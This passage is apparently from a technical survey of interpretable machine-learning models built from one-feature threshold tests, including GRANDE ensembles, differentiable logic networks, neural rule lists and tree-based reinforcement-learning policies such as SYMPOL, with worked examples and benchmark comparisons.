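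GRANDE's other addition is to give every leaf a weight as well as a prediction. An applicant reaches one leaf in each tree, and a softmax over the weights of those leaves determines each tree's share of the final prediction. A tree can therefore count heavily for applicants it handles well and very little for everyone else, whereas in a random forest every tree counts equally. When each tree has a single weight instead of one per leaf, the average score falls from 0.807 to 0.786. About half of that loss comes from one dataset, madelon, where the score drops from 0.803 to 0.606.

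The choice of optimiser is unusually important when gradients are sparse, as in the three-feature node, where one applicant changes only a few of the stored numbers. Marton found that GRANDE averages 0.793 with Adam, which smooths gradients over time and adapts the step size for each parameter. The average falls to 0.710 without the smoothing and to 0.463 with plain gradient descent.

### Nineteen datasets and three rivals

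Marton and colleagues tuned GRANDE, CatBoost, XGBoost and NODE with 250 trials each on the 19 harder datasets. Their main summary is a normalised mean, which sets the best method on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0 before averaging:

| | Normalised mean | Plain mean F1 | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRANDE | 0.776 | 0.807 | 10 |
| CatBoost | 0.671 | 0.801 | 5 |
| XGBoost | 0.483 | 0.792 | 2 |
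| NODE | 0.327 | 0.775 | 2 |

Normalising makes the differences look large, because a lead of 0.001 on a dataset where the four methods score close together can count as much as a lead of 0.1 elsewhere. In plain averages, GRANDE leads CatBoost by 0.006, and the lead shrinks to 0.002 without one small dataset about failed climate simulations, where GRANDE scores 0.853 and CatBoost 0.778. GRANDE's lead is also less clear by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate in each class. GRANDE still has the higher normalised mean, but CatBoost has a slightly better average of reciprocal ranks (1 for first place, ½ for second and so on), 0.693 against 0.689.

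GRANDE does best on small datasets. It comes first on seven of the eight smallest, which have 500 to 2,534 rows. On the other eleven it comes first three times, never by more than 0.005. It is last of the four methods on phoneme, a speech dataset with 5,404 rows and five features (0.846, with CatBoost at 0.876), and on Adult (0.790, with XGBoost at 0.798). On madelon it trails CatBoost by 0.058. It also trains slowly, averaging 47 seconds per run, compared with 4 for CatBoost and 0.2 for XGBoost, though NODE takes 131.

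XGBoost and CatBoost also use hard one-feature tests, so their results show how GRANDE's training method compares with boosting. NODE is the only rival that mixes features. GRANDE leads it by 0.032, but most of that lead probably comes from GRANDE's leaf weights rather than its restriction to one-feature tests, since replacing the leaf weights with one weight per tree removes two thirds of the lead while leaving those tests in place. The rest could come from NODE's soft tests or oblivious trees as easily as from its mixing of features. The comparison did not include a version of GRANDE with multi-feature tests.

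### From 1,024 trees back to one rule

Using an ensemble improves accuracy considerably. On the harder datasets, with default settings, the average rises from 0.725 for one GradTree to 0.793 for GRANDE. Going from CART to a random forest adds only 0.013, but default settings seem to disadvantage the random forest, since tuning raises its average to 0.788 and GRANDE's to 0.807.

A GradTree prediction rests on one short list of tests, while a GRANDE prediction can rest on 1,024 lists, one from each tree in the ensemble, together with 1,024 leaf weights. Every applicant still falls in a box, because the overlap of several boxes is also a box, and one could in principle write down its lower and upper limits for each feature. But the limits come from so many tests that the box is usually tiny and explains little about why the model made that prediction.

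Leaf weights can make some of the ensemble's predictions interpretable again. Marton and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of 11,055 websites, some of which are phishing sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In this data, every site with a prefix or suffix added to its domain name is a phishing site. For one such site, a single tree of depth two receives 94% of the total weight and the other 1,023 trees share the remaining 6%, so a reader can see nearly the whole basis for the prediction in that one tree.

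One leaf of this tree predicts phishing with a value of 0.999 and has a weight of 11.45. Another has a less certain value of 0.372 and a weight of −5.14. Because softmax exponentiates the weights, the tree counts about 16 million times less, relative to the other trees, for a site that reaches the second leaf than for one that reaches the first. The tree therefore has a meaningful influence on the prediction only when its rule applies.

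Results from Anchors, an outside method, support this reading. Anchors searches for a short condition under which a model almost always gives the same prediction. For GRANDE it returned the prefix rule alone, while for XGBoost, CatBoost and NODE it returned longer conditions that cover fewer sites. All of these conditions were fully reliable on the data.

This is a favourable case, though, because a single small tree could have found a rule without exceptions. The ensemble is useful for the difficult sites. Of the 2,211 test sites, CART misclassifies 184 and GRANDE 71. Marton and colleagues do not examine a site that CART gets wrong and GRANDE gets right, and for such a site the weight may well be spread over many trees. Marton reports specialist trees on most of the 19 datasets, which suggests that the phishing result is not a fluke, but one of these trees won't necessarily dominate the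 prediction that someone wants explained.

Even the 94% share depends on the leaves the site reaches in all the other trees, so it is less self-contained than a path in a single tree. If a property that the dominant tree doesn't test changed, that tree's two tests would give the same answers, but another tree's weight could rise enough to take over. A reader can see the rule in one tree but needs all 1,024 to confirm that it decides the outcome.

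## Logic networks and rule lists with a threshold layer at the input

A differentiable logic network makes all its one-feature tests in a single layer at the input, whereas a GRANDE ensemble can hold more than a thousand trees, each with its own tests. The logic network's later layers only combine the yes-or-no results. Its thresholds are the same for every applicant, as in Deep Neural Decision Trees but not in LEURN. It learns a limited number of rules that each cover many boxes, while Deep Neural Decision Trees learn a separate prediction for every box.

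### Thresholds, gates and a weighted sum

In 2022, Petersen and colleagues built networks from logic gates such as AND and OR, and used gradient descent to select the gates. Yue and Jha adapted the idea to tabular data, first for classification in 2024 and then for predicting numbers. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (Yue and Jha, 2025) describes three kinds of layer.

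The threshold layer gives each numerical feature six or ten tests. During training, each test is soft:

answer = sigmoid(s (x − b) / τ)

Here x is the feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1, b is the threshold, s is a slope and τ is the temperature. A negative slope makes the test true below the threshold instead of above it. After training, a hard step replaces the sigmoid, and the test is true if s(x − b) is positive. Each feature's thresholds start at the cuts of a decision tree fitted to that feature alone. If training pushes a threshold below 0 or above 1, the test gives the same result for every input and drops out.

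Training determines the type of each gate in the logic layers and the two signals that enter it. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible types. The program keeps a score for every option, turns the scores into shares with a softmax, and mixes the options in those proportions. This requires a version of each gate that works on numbers between 0 and 1. For inputs A and B, AND becomes AB, OR becomes A + B − AB, and "A and not B" becomes A − AB. After training, only the highest-scoring option remains. To keep the search manageable, Yue and Jha allow each gate only eight of the 16 types and eight candidate signals for each input.

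The sum layer multiplies each output of the last logic layer by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. It also learns which outputs to omit. The classification version has no coefficients. Each class has its own set of rules, and the model predicts the class with the most satisfied rules.

The temperature is lowered gradually during training, and a straight-through gradient lets the forward pass use hard choices from the start. The threshold outputs also go directly to the later logic layers, so a gate deep in the network can still use the result of a single threshold test.

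### From gates to a formula

Suppose the bank wants to predict what percentage of a loan it will recover. Incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, in thousands of dollars, so an income of 40 becomes 0.4 and a debt of 25 becomes 0.5. One gate combines the tests "income above 40" and "debt above 25". For an applicant with an income of 52 and a debt of 12, and with both slopes at their starting value of 2, the soft values are:

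| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.05 | Hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 40 | 0.56 | 0.99 | yes |
| Debt above 25 | 0.37 | 0.00 | no |
| Income above 40 and debt not above 25 | 0.35 | 0.99 | yes |

If the gate type is not yet fixed, and "A and not B" has a 70% share and OR has 30%, the soft output at temperature 1 is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.46. The gradient then shows which type would have brought the prediction closer to the true value.

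Suppose the finished network keeps three gates. One is always true and has a coefficient of 40, one is the gate above with a coefficient of 35, and the last reverses the test "debt above 10" and has a coefficient of 15. The whole network is then

recovered percentage = 40 + 35 × [income above 40 and debt not above 25] + 15 × [debt not above 10],

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. The three thresholds divide all applicants into six boxes:

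| | Debt not above 10 | Debt above 10 but not above 25 | Debt above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income not above 40 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Income above 40 | 90 | 75 | 40 |

The equivalent decision tree has five leaves and tests income first. On the low-income side, one test of debt against 10 separates 55 from 40. On the high-income side, a test of debt against 25 splits off the leaf with 40, and a further test against 10 separates 90 from 75.

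The formula also gives predictions for boxes without training data. Suppose no past borrower had both a high income and a debt of at most 10. The network can still learn the 35 from high-income borrowers with larger debts and the 15 from low-income borrowers, and it predicts 90 for the empty box. As with LEURN's extrapolated thresholds, the prediction is right only if the two effects are additive.

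Real networks are larger. With two inputs per gate, a rule can depend on at most two tests after one logic layer, four after two layers and 16 after four. Ten thresholds on each of six features divide the input space into 11⁶ boxes, about 1.8 million, so the equivalent tree can be very large even when the formula is short. Yue and Jha use a symbolic algebra program to simplify the formulas after training.

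### Fifteen regression tables

Yue and Jha compared DLNs with ten other methods on 15 public tables with 231 to 15,324 training rows each. They trained every method ten times per table and tried 128 combinations of settings. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The last column gives the number of elementary logic operations a chip would need for one prediction.

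| Method | Mixes features in a test? | Mean R² | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | no | 0.852 | 625,000 |
| Random forest | no | 0.815 | 175,000 |
| DLN | no | 0.810 | 29,800 |
| Ordinary network | yes | 0.808 | 2,590,000 |
| Single decision tree | no | 0.777 | 1,550 |

The DLN beats the single tree on 12 of the 15 tables. Its average score is nearly equal to the ordinary network's, but the results vary with table size. The DLN scores higher on all seven tables with about 1,000 training rows or fewer, while the ordinary network scores higher on six of the eight larger ones, including the four largest. The ordinary network's biggest leads on the larger tables are about 0.05, on airfoil noise and abalone age. One would expect this pattern if restricting a network to a few thresholds per feature protects it from overfitting small samples and limits what it can learn from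 large ones. But DLNs also differ from ordinary networks in their gates, sparse wiring and training, so the pattern can't be credited to one-feature tests alone.

On a table of power-grid stability data with 12 numerical features, the ordinary network scores 0.968 and the single tree only 0.755. The DLN scores 0.936 and XGBoost 0.955 with the same kind of one-feature tests as the tree, which suggests that the tree's low score is due more to how it combines the tests than to the tests themselves. The DLN and XGBoost add up many rules, so they can approximate a gradual relationship in small steps, while the tree takes each prediction from a single leaf.

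The operation counts measure how much computation a model needs to run, which is different from how hard it is to read. Yue and Jha do not report how many rules a typical network contains, but the three trained networks they draw are small enough to follow. One predicts medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.866 from four of 14 input columns, and another predicts the resistance of yacht hulls with an R² of 0.997 from three of six. The third predicts house prices with an R² of 0.758, well above the 0.679 that DLNs average on that table, so it is not a typical run.

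On an ordinary processor, the DLN took 12.6 microseconds to make one prediction, the ordinary network 39.8 and XGBoost 227. Yue and Jha compiled the DLN into specialised C code but ran the ordinary network in PyTorch, a general-purpose library, so part of the DLN's lead over it comes from the software. The lead was smaller with 32 cases at a time, when the DLN took 1.11 microseconds per case and the ordinary network 1.62.

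They also removed parts of the design one at a time, with a smaller search over settings. The full design scored 0.802. It scored 0.785 without the falling temperature and 0.782 without the direct connections from the threshold layer to later gates. Learning gates and wiring in separate phases, which had worked better for classification, scored 0.799, too close to the full design for the difference to matter much.

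*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (Yue and Jha, 2025) applies the method to 51 datasets of sequences such as sensor readings. A program first summarises each sequence in 10 to 40 statistics, and the threshold layer then applies 10 or 14 tests to each statistic. Every test still uses only one number, but a reader has to know what the statistic means to understand the rule.

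### And and Or with weights

*Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2024) also combines conditions through layers of And and Or, but gives each input to a node its own weight. Across 22 public classification datasets, its networks ranked cases better than ordinary networks and about as well as random forests and boosting, with only about 1,000 parameters on average. To explain a prediction, a program drops the Or branches that are false for the case and merges repeated conditions, so "income above 30" and "income above 40" become "income above 40", leaving a single list of conditions. However, the nodes work with values between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. With weights of 1, an And node turns inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 into 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and it gives the same output for 0.9 and 0.6. Features that enter such a node as plain numbers therefore trade off against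 each other, and the border between yes and no slants, even though the explanation looks like a path of one-feature tests.

### A rule list is a one-sided tree

A rule list is a series of "if" statements in which the first rule that applies makes the prediction. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) introduced NeuRules, a network that learns the thresholds, the rules and their order together. On a table of heart patients, its first rule predicts disease if the patient has no chest pain, even during exercise, and an ST depression (a reading from an electrocardiogram) between 0.88 and 5.24. If that rule does not apply, the next one predicts disease for women aged between 45.5 and 66.4 without chest pain. The third predicts no disease if resting blood pressure is below 151, ST depression is below 2.65 and a thallium scan is normal. A doctor reading these rules can see that the absence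 of chest pain counts towards disease, and can ask why.

A rule list is a tree that grows on one side only. If an input satisfies a rule, its path ends in a leaf; otherwise it goes on to the next rule. But each rule combines several one-feature tests, and an input can fail any of them. A tree that makes one test at a time therefore has to repeat the rest of the list after every possible failure, whereas the list contains each rule only once. Nine rules with three tests each, followed by a default prediction, can expand into 29,524 leaves, although many of the paths require contradictory test results.

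NeuRules makes three hard choices soft during training. The first is the interval. A condition such as "debt between 10 and 25" has a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and its soft value is

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t)),

which is the middle bin's share in a Deep Neural Decision Tree with two cut points. Each rule has its own limits, which is why ST depression has different limits in the first and third heart rules. Xu and colleagues lower the temperature t from 0.2 to 0.05 in the second half of training. On the bank's scaled debts, a debt of 12 gets a value of 0.48 for this condition at the start and 0.69 at the end, so the test is still far from hard near a limit. The program switches to strict limits only after training.

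To combine conditions into a rule, NeuRules uses a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, values of 1 and 0.5 give 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67, and a single 0 makes the whole rule 0, as it should for "and". A weight of zero removes a condition. But once a rule is exactly 0, small changes to the weights make no difference, so training could never remove the condition that blocks it. Xu and colleagues therefore add a little slack:

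rule = Σ wⱼ / Σ [ wⱼ (1 + η) / (πⱼ + η) ], with η = ε / Σ wⱼ,

where πⱼ is the soft value of condition j and wⱼ its weight. With ε at 0.001 and two weights of 1, one false condition now leaves the rule at about 0.001, and a gradient gets through. Without the slack, the average F1 score drops by 0.33.

Xu and colleagues show that reducing the weight of a false condition, one that the patient fails, would raise the rule's value. Training therefore reduces that weight when the rule should cover the patient, but increases it when the rule should exclude the patient. Their explanation that the weight shrinks with every update, which prunes the rule, holds only in the first case.

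A learned priority for each rule sets the order, and the highest-priority rule that applies to a patient determines the prediction. During training, a softmax with added random noise spreads the decision over several rules, and a falling temperature concentrates it on one. A penalty also discourages rules that decide fewer than 20% of cases. Ten rules cannot all reach 20%, so the penalty never disappears and pulls them towards equal shares. This should help reduce overfitting, much like a minimum leaf size in a tree, but it also discourages rules for rare exceptions.

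### NeuRules against other rule learners

Xu and colleagues tested NeuRules on 22 tables with two classes and allowed every method ten rules. NeuRules had the best mean F1 score, 0.79, followed by RL-Net (0.77), a neural rule list with a fixed order, and Classy (0.76), which searches for a list that compresses the data well. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, scored 0.73.

One failed run lowers RIPPER's average. On a table about juvenile delinquency, its F1 score is 0.03 and its accuracy is 13%, which is the share of the rarer class, so it must have predicted that class for nearly everyone. Without this table, RIPPER averages 0.77 and NeuRules 0.80. On six tables with more than two classes, the published averages are 0.88 for NeuRules, 0.82 for RL-Net and 0.78 for Classy, but these match the individual scores only if the hardest table is left out. With all six, NeuRules still leads with 0.83,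 against 0.75 for RL-Net and 0.74 for Classy.

The rules are usually short, with a median of four conditions compared with two for RIPPER, but a few very long rules raise the mean to 7.85.

All the competitors were rule learners, so these results don't show how much accuracy a rule list gives up. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) included NeuRules in a wider comparison on 42 classification tables. NeuRules had a macro F1 score of 65.8 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for a single CART tree and 77.8 for a random forest. On a second benchmark of 38 tasks, NeuRules ranked cases better than CART, with an AUC of 0.739 against 0.668. CART's probabilities on that benchmark were very overconfident, so its trees had probably grown too large.

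Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also looked for the cause of such deficits in four related methods, including GradTree and RL-Net. They kept the rules each method had learned and fitted only new weights for combining them. Each method's average score rose, by 0.8 to 4.4 points, although one gain was not statistically clear. They then built 30 trees with random tests, turned the leaves into rules and learned only the weights. This scored 72.2, compared with 57.9 to 67.0 for the four methods as published. With the same number of rules, however, learned rules scored 5 to 14 points higher than random ones, so the search for rules matters, especially for anyone who wants few of them.

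This is a disadvantage for rule lists, which use a single rule for each prediction. FLARE, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own method, adds weighted contributions from all its rules. Counting only the five largest contributions to each prediction lowered its performance by 3.2 points. A regression DLN also adds weighted rules. The classification DLN counts every rule equally, which these results suggest is a weakness, though Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not test DLNs.

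### Where the thresholds should sit

A designer can place thresholds before training, at equal distances or according to the data, or let gradient descent move them. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. WARP is a logic network that describes a two-input gate with four learned numbers instead of 16, but the comparison concerns only its input layer. This layer tests each feature against a series of rising thresholds, and each test produces one bit. To keep the thresholds in order while they move, the network learns the gaps between them and passes each gap through a function with only positive outputs.

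The main test used measurements of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The features differed greatly in range and distribution. Gerlach and colleagues trained small networks ten times for each number of bits per feature. Equally spaced thresholds gave the worst results and the most variation between runs. Thresholds placed according to each feature's distribution reached their best accuracy, roughly 70%, with about 20 bits per feature, while learned thresholds reached a similar accuracy with five.

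Learning the thresholds therefore reduced the number of tests needed but did not noticeably raise the best accuracy. Someone reading the network has much less to follow, since five thresholds divide a feature into six intervals and 20 divide it into 21. The scores are the best validation accuracies reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the performance of all three options. The advantage of learning was also smaller when the connections from the tests to the first gates were fixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, learned thresholds improved the final accuracy but made training less stable. The network there had only two thresholds, shared by all pixels and colours, because separate thresholds for each pixel were too hard to train.

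NeuRules provides a second comparison, but its published figures are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues write that fixing the thresholds in advance with k-means, a clustering method, lowers F1 by 0.03, while their detailed results show a loss of 0.14. Much of the larger loss must have a cause other than threshold placement, because the score also falls from 0.93 to 0.33 on a table of Android malware that has no continuous features. The data preparation probably damaged the yes-or-no columns. On the four tables with only numerical features, learned thresholds average 0.81, equally spaced ones 0.70 and k-means ones 0.67.

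That is a large gain, but a different learner can make up for fixed thresholds. On two of the same four tables, a Bayesian rule list with only five preset cut points per feature scored 0.01 higher than NeuRules. FLARE starts with boundaries that follow the distribution of each feature. Letting the boundaries move, together with two other changes to the rules, raised its score by only half a point out of 100. Learned thresholds seem to matter most in models with few tests or few rules, which are also the models a person could read.

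### One set of cuts for everyone

Fixed thresholds make it possible to describe the whole model. The owner of a DLN can list every threshold on debt once, and the list holds for all applicants. A feature that appears in no rule has no effect on any applicant's result. In LEURN, only the first layer's thresholds can be listed this way.

Later layers cannot refine a cut. Like a Deep Neural Decision Tree, a DLN applies every cut to all applicants, though its gates can confine a cut's effect to one group. A cut that matters to only one group still uses up one of the six or ten tests on that feature, and the direct connections to later layers only pass on the same test results. NeuRules is less restricted because each rule has its own limits, but it still cannot adjust those limits to the applicant.

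One of the regression datasets may show this drawback. On voice recordings from patients with Parkinson's disease, a single decision tree reaches an R² of 0.920 and the DLN 0.859, the DLN's largest deficit against the tree. The dataset holds 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, and a tree can keep splitting on features such as age until it isolates individuals. Yue and Jha divided recordings rather than patients between training and test data, so the same patient can appear in both, and isolating individuals helps on the test. The tree's finer splits might not help at all in predictions for new patients.

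## SYMPOL: control policies made of one-feature tests

Trees of one-feature tests can also control a machine or a simulated vehicle. Each decision then changes the situation for the next one, whereas a mistake in predicting one row of a table has no effect on the next row. Researchers train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximise the total reward.

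In CartPole, a standard exercise, a cart carries an upright pole, and the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right, and it earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500.

### Copying a network or hardening a soft tree

Most tree policies are converted from another kind of model. One method is to train an ordinary network and then fit a tree that imitates it. The simplest version records the states the network meets and the actions it takes, then uses CART to fit a tree to the record. But the record covers only states that the network reached. If a tree balancing a pole pushes the wrong way once, the pole may lean further than it ever did under the network, and the record has no examples of what to do from there.

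*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, introduced VIPER, which was designed to learn from those states too. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the procedure, the latest tree controls the agent, and the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken. CART then fits a new tree to all the examples collected so far, and after several rounds VIPER keeps the best tree. VIPER takes this loop from an earlier method, DAgger, and adds information about how much each action is worth, to make the tree match the network most closely where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

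Even then, the tree is copying a network that wasn't trained to be easy to copy. The network's border between "push left" and "push right" usually slants through all four features, and a small tree can only approximate it with boxes. A different strategy might suit a small tree better, but imitation only trains the tree to match the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible reward for their size.

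The other route is to train a soft tree by gradient descent and harden it afterwards. The usual procedure keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test and replaces the sigmoid with a hard step. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, show a soft tree for CartPole whose first test is

sigmoid(−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99).

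Suppose the position is 0.8, the velocity 0.5, the angle −0.1 and the angular velocity 0. The sum is −0.17, so the soft test sends 46% of the weight to the yes branch and 54% to the no branch. Hardening keeps only the position, which turns the test into "position below 0.87" and sends all the weight to the yes branch. Every path contains several such tests, and the policy was trained without checking how well their hardened versions work together.

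### Policy gradients for a hard tree

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, avoids the conversion by using a GradTree as the policy from the start. The tree is seven levels deep. Each leaf holds a probability for every action or, if the action is a number such as a force, the average of a bell curve from which the agent draws that number.

A second model, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, its advantage A is positive, and training makes the action more likely. Marton and colleagues mainly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm that maximises the average of

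min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps r within the two limits. Suppose a leaf gives "push right" a probability of 60%, and the push works better than expected. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 72%, which discourages large changes in a single update. The leaf probabilities receive this gradient directly. The thresholds and the choice of features receive it through GradTree's straight-through gradients, so the agent always acts with hard one-feature tests.

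Training a tree this way is unstable. As in any GradTree, a change at the root disrupts every level below, and in reinforcement learning the states themselves also change whenever the policy does. Marton and colleagues made four changes to deal with this:

- The critic is an ordinary network, which nobody has to read because the finished agent doesn't use it.
- The agent collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. Early updates are therefore frequent, and later ones rest on more varied data.
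- The batch size, the number of examples behind each gradient step, grows at the same rate, which makes the gradients less noisy.
- Weight decay steadily shrinks the feature scores and leaf values, so that no choice becomes too entrenched to reverse. It leaves the thresholds alone, because a large threshold is not a sign of an entrenched choice.

To measure the effect of each change, they removed one at a time and scored the results on a scale where the best version on each task gets 1:

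| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | 0.99 |
| Without weight decay | 0.87 |
| Without growing experience | 0.60 |
| Without growing batches | 0.37 |
| Without a separate design for the critic | 0.08 |

The last row suggests that a tree policy needs a critic that can combine features. But in that version the policy and the critic also had to share training settings, which may account for part of the drop.

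### What conversion costs

Marton and colleagues compared the methods on five control tasks. These included Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm; Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft and 200 points count as a success; Mountain Car, where it drives a weak car out of a valley; and Pendulum, where it swings up a rod and holds it there. They trained each method five times, for a million steps each time, and tested each run on five episodes.

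In the table, the first number is the trained model's reward in validation episodes, and the second is the test reward of the model the agent finally uses. Higher is better for both. The imitated trees have up to eight levels.

| Task | Ordinary network | SYMPOL | Network, then imitated tree | Soft tree, then hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 |
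| Acrobot | −71 → −72 | −79 → −80 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 → 241 | −9 → −57 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 |
| Mountain Car | 95 → 95 | 87 → 94 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 |
| Pendulum | −169 → −191 | −305 → −323 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 |

Imitation barely reduces performance on Acrobot and Mountain Car but lowers it a lot on Lunar Lander and Pendulum. Hardening the soft tree severely reduces performance on every task except Mountain Car, where the soft tree had learned nothing useful.

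Marton and colleagues summarise the losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. It averages 2.5 for the imitated trees in the table, 3.1 for the hardened trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average is misleadingly low because a gain on Mountain Car (−1.04) cancels losses on Pendulum (0.47) and Lunar Lander (0.37). Since SYMPOL involves no conversion, those differences must come from chance and from using validation scores to choose settings. The other two methods' losses on Lunar Lander and Pendulum are far too large for that explanation.

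VIPER did little better than the simpler imitation, scoring 480 on CartPole and −169 on Lunar Lander at the same depth. The original VIPER paper reported a perfect score on CartPole, but on an older version that ended after 200 steps.

Although SYMPOL avoids conversion, it does not match the network. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scores −57 and the network scores 241. One-feature tests don't obviously explain this gap, because the soft tree mixes features freely and scores even lower, at −124. On Pendulum, too, the soft tree (−310) scores only slightly higher than SYMPOL (−323), while the network reaches −191. Mountain Car suits one-feature tests unusually well. The main rule in SYMPOL's tree tests only velocity, accelerating left when it is negative and right when it is positive, which builds up speed with every swing.

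With A2C, an older and less stable training algorithm, SYMPOL scored 58 on Mountain Car. The network scored 0, so there was no useful policy to imitate.

### Grid worlds

SYMPOL comes closer to the network in MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of squares. The agent sees a 3 × 3 area, and each test asks whether a particular object, such as a wall or lava, is on a particular square. These are the average test rewards:

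| | Empty room | Locked door | Lava, small room | Lava, larger room | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.760 | 0.951 |
| SYMPOL | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.939 |
| Soft tree | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.839 | 0.953 | 0.954 |
| Imitated tree, depth 8 | 0.845 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
| Hardened soft tree | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.262 | 0.381 | 0.932 |

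Marton and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that one-feature tests suit environments made of distinct objects. SYMPOL's only clear lead over the network is in the larger lava room, where the soft tree, whose tests mix features, scores exactly the same as SYMPOL. A tree trained to imitate the network also beats it there, so the network probably trained badly on that task.

### A shortcut in the tree

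DistShift, the last of these worlds, led to a case study in generalisation to a changed environment, whereas the table datasets test prediction on new cases from the same source. The goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves, so an agent can earn a high reward in every test episode without having learned to look for the goal.

SYMPOL's agent had done just that. Marton and colleagues found that its tests mostly made it keep the square on its left empty, which in this room amounts to following the wall, and avoid stepping into lava. Following the wall leads to the corner where the goal happens to be. The tree had no rule for getting around lava that blocked the route. This kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

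They then moved the goal and the lava. In one layout, the agent followed the wall and got stuck at the lava. In another, it passed the goal immediately to its left and got stuck at the lava further on.

The reward in the original room did not reveal the failure. SYMPOL scored 0.939, and all five methods scored between 0.932 and 0.954. Measuring reward in the changed rooms would have exposed the failure without anyone reading a tree, but someone would first have had to think of those changes, and the tree showed which ones to try. Marton and colleagues write that policies nobody can read fail in the same way, but they report no rewards for any method in the changed rooms.

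They retrained SYMPOL with the goal and the lava in random places. The new tree has seven tests and eight leaves. In this version of it, the first row that fits determines the action:

| What the agent sees | Action |
|---|---|
| goal on the left | turn left |
| goal on the right | turn right |
| no wall two squares ahead, lava directly ahead | turn right |
| no wall two squares ahead, no lava directly ahead | move forward |
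| wall two squares ahead, goal diagonally ahead on the right, lava on the right | turn left |
| wall two squares ahead, goal diagonally ahead on the right, no lava on the right | move forward |
| wall two squares ahead, goal directly ahead | move forward |
| wall two squares ahead, none of the above | turn left |

The goal now appears in five of the eight rows, and the agent reached it in both layouts where the old tree had failed. The improvement came from the varied training rooms, which might have helped an ordinary network just as much.

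The new tree also has a flaw that Marton and colleagues do not mention. In the sixth row, the agent moves forward without testing the square directly ahead, so it walks into lava if that square contains any. The random rooms may never have combined a wall, a goal and lava in this way, in which case the rewards from those rooms would not have revealed the problem.

### Continuous control trees

Paleja and colleagues had already found another way to avoid hardening a tree after training. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced their interpretable continuous control trees, and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the work. Each test starts as a weighted sum, as in a soft tree, but the program reduces it to one feature every time the agent acts, both during and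 after training.

For example, a test might have the weights 2 and 1, a constant of 1 and the input (2, 3). The full sum is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 6. The program keeps only the feature with the largest weight, which leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Since 3 is positive, the answer is yes, and the test is equivalent to "first feature above 0.5". A straight-through gradient still reaches both weights, so the second feature can later replace the first. If its weight rose to 2.1, the test would become "second feature above about 0.48", a threshold based on a constant that training had fitted to the first feature. GradTree avoids this problem by giving each feature its own threshold.

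Each leaf can hold a constant action or a short formula. In one tree for Lunar Lander, a leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. It sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2. With such formulas, the action varies within a leaf's box, and a formula can combine two features even though each test uses only one.

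Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on two standard control tasks and four driving tasks. These are the average rewards on four of the six:

| | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring road | Figure-eight road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ordinary network | 299 | 478 | 1,012 | 1,104 |
| Medium ordinary network | 289 | 468 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
| Soft tree | 226 | 465 | 1,248 | 1,033 |
| Soft tree after hardening | −452 | −43,526 | 665 | 323 |
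| Imitated tree, simple copying | −286 | −359 | 503 | 831 |
| Imitated tree, DAgger | 185 | 395 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Control tree, constant leaves | 192 | 374 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
| Control tree, two features per leaf | 258 | 459 | 1,280 | 1,089 |

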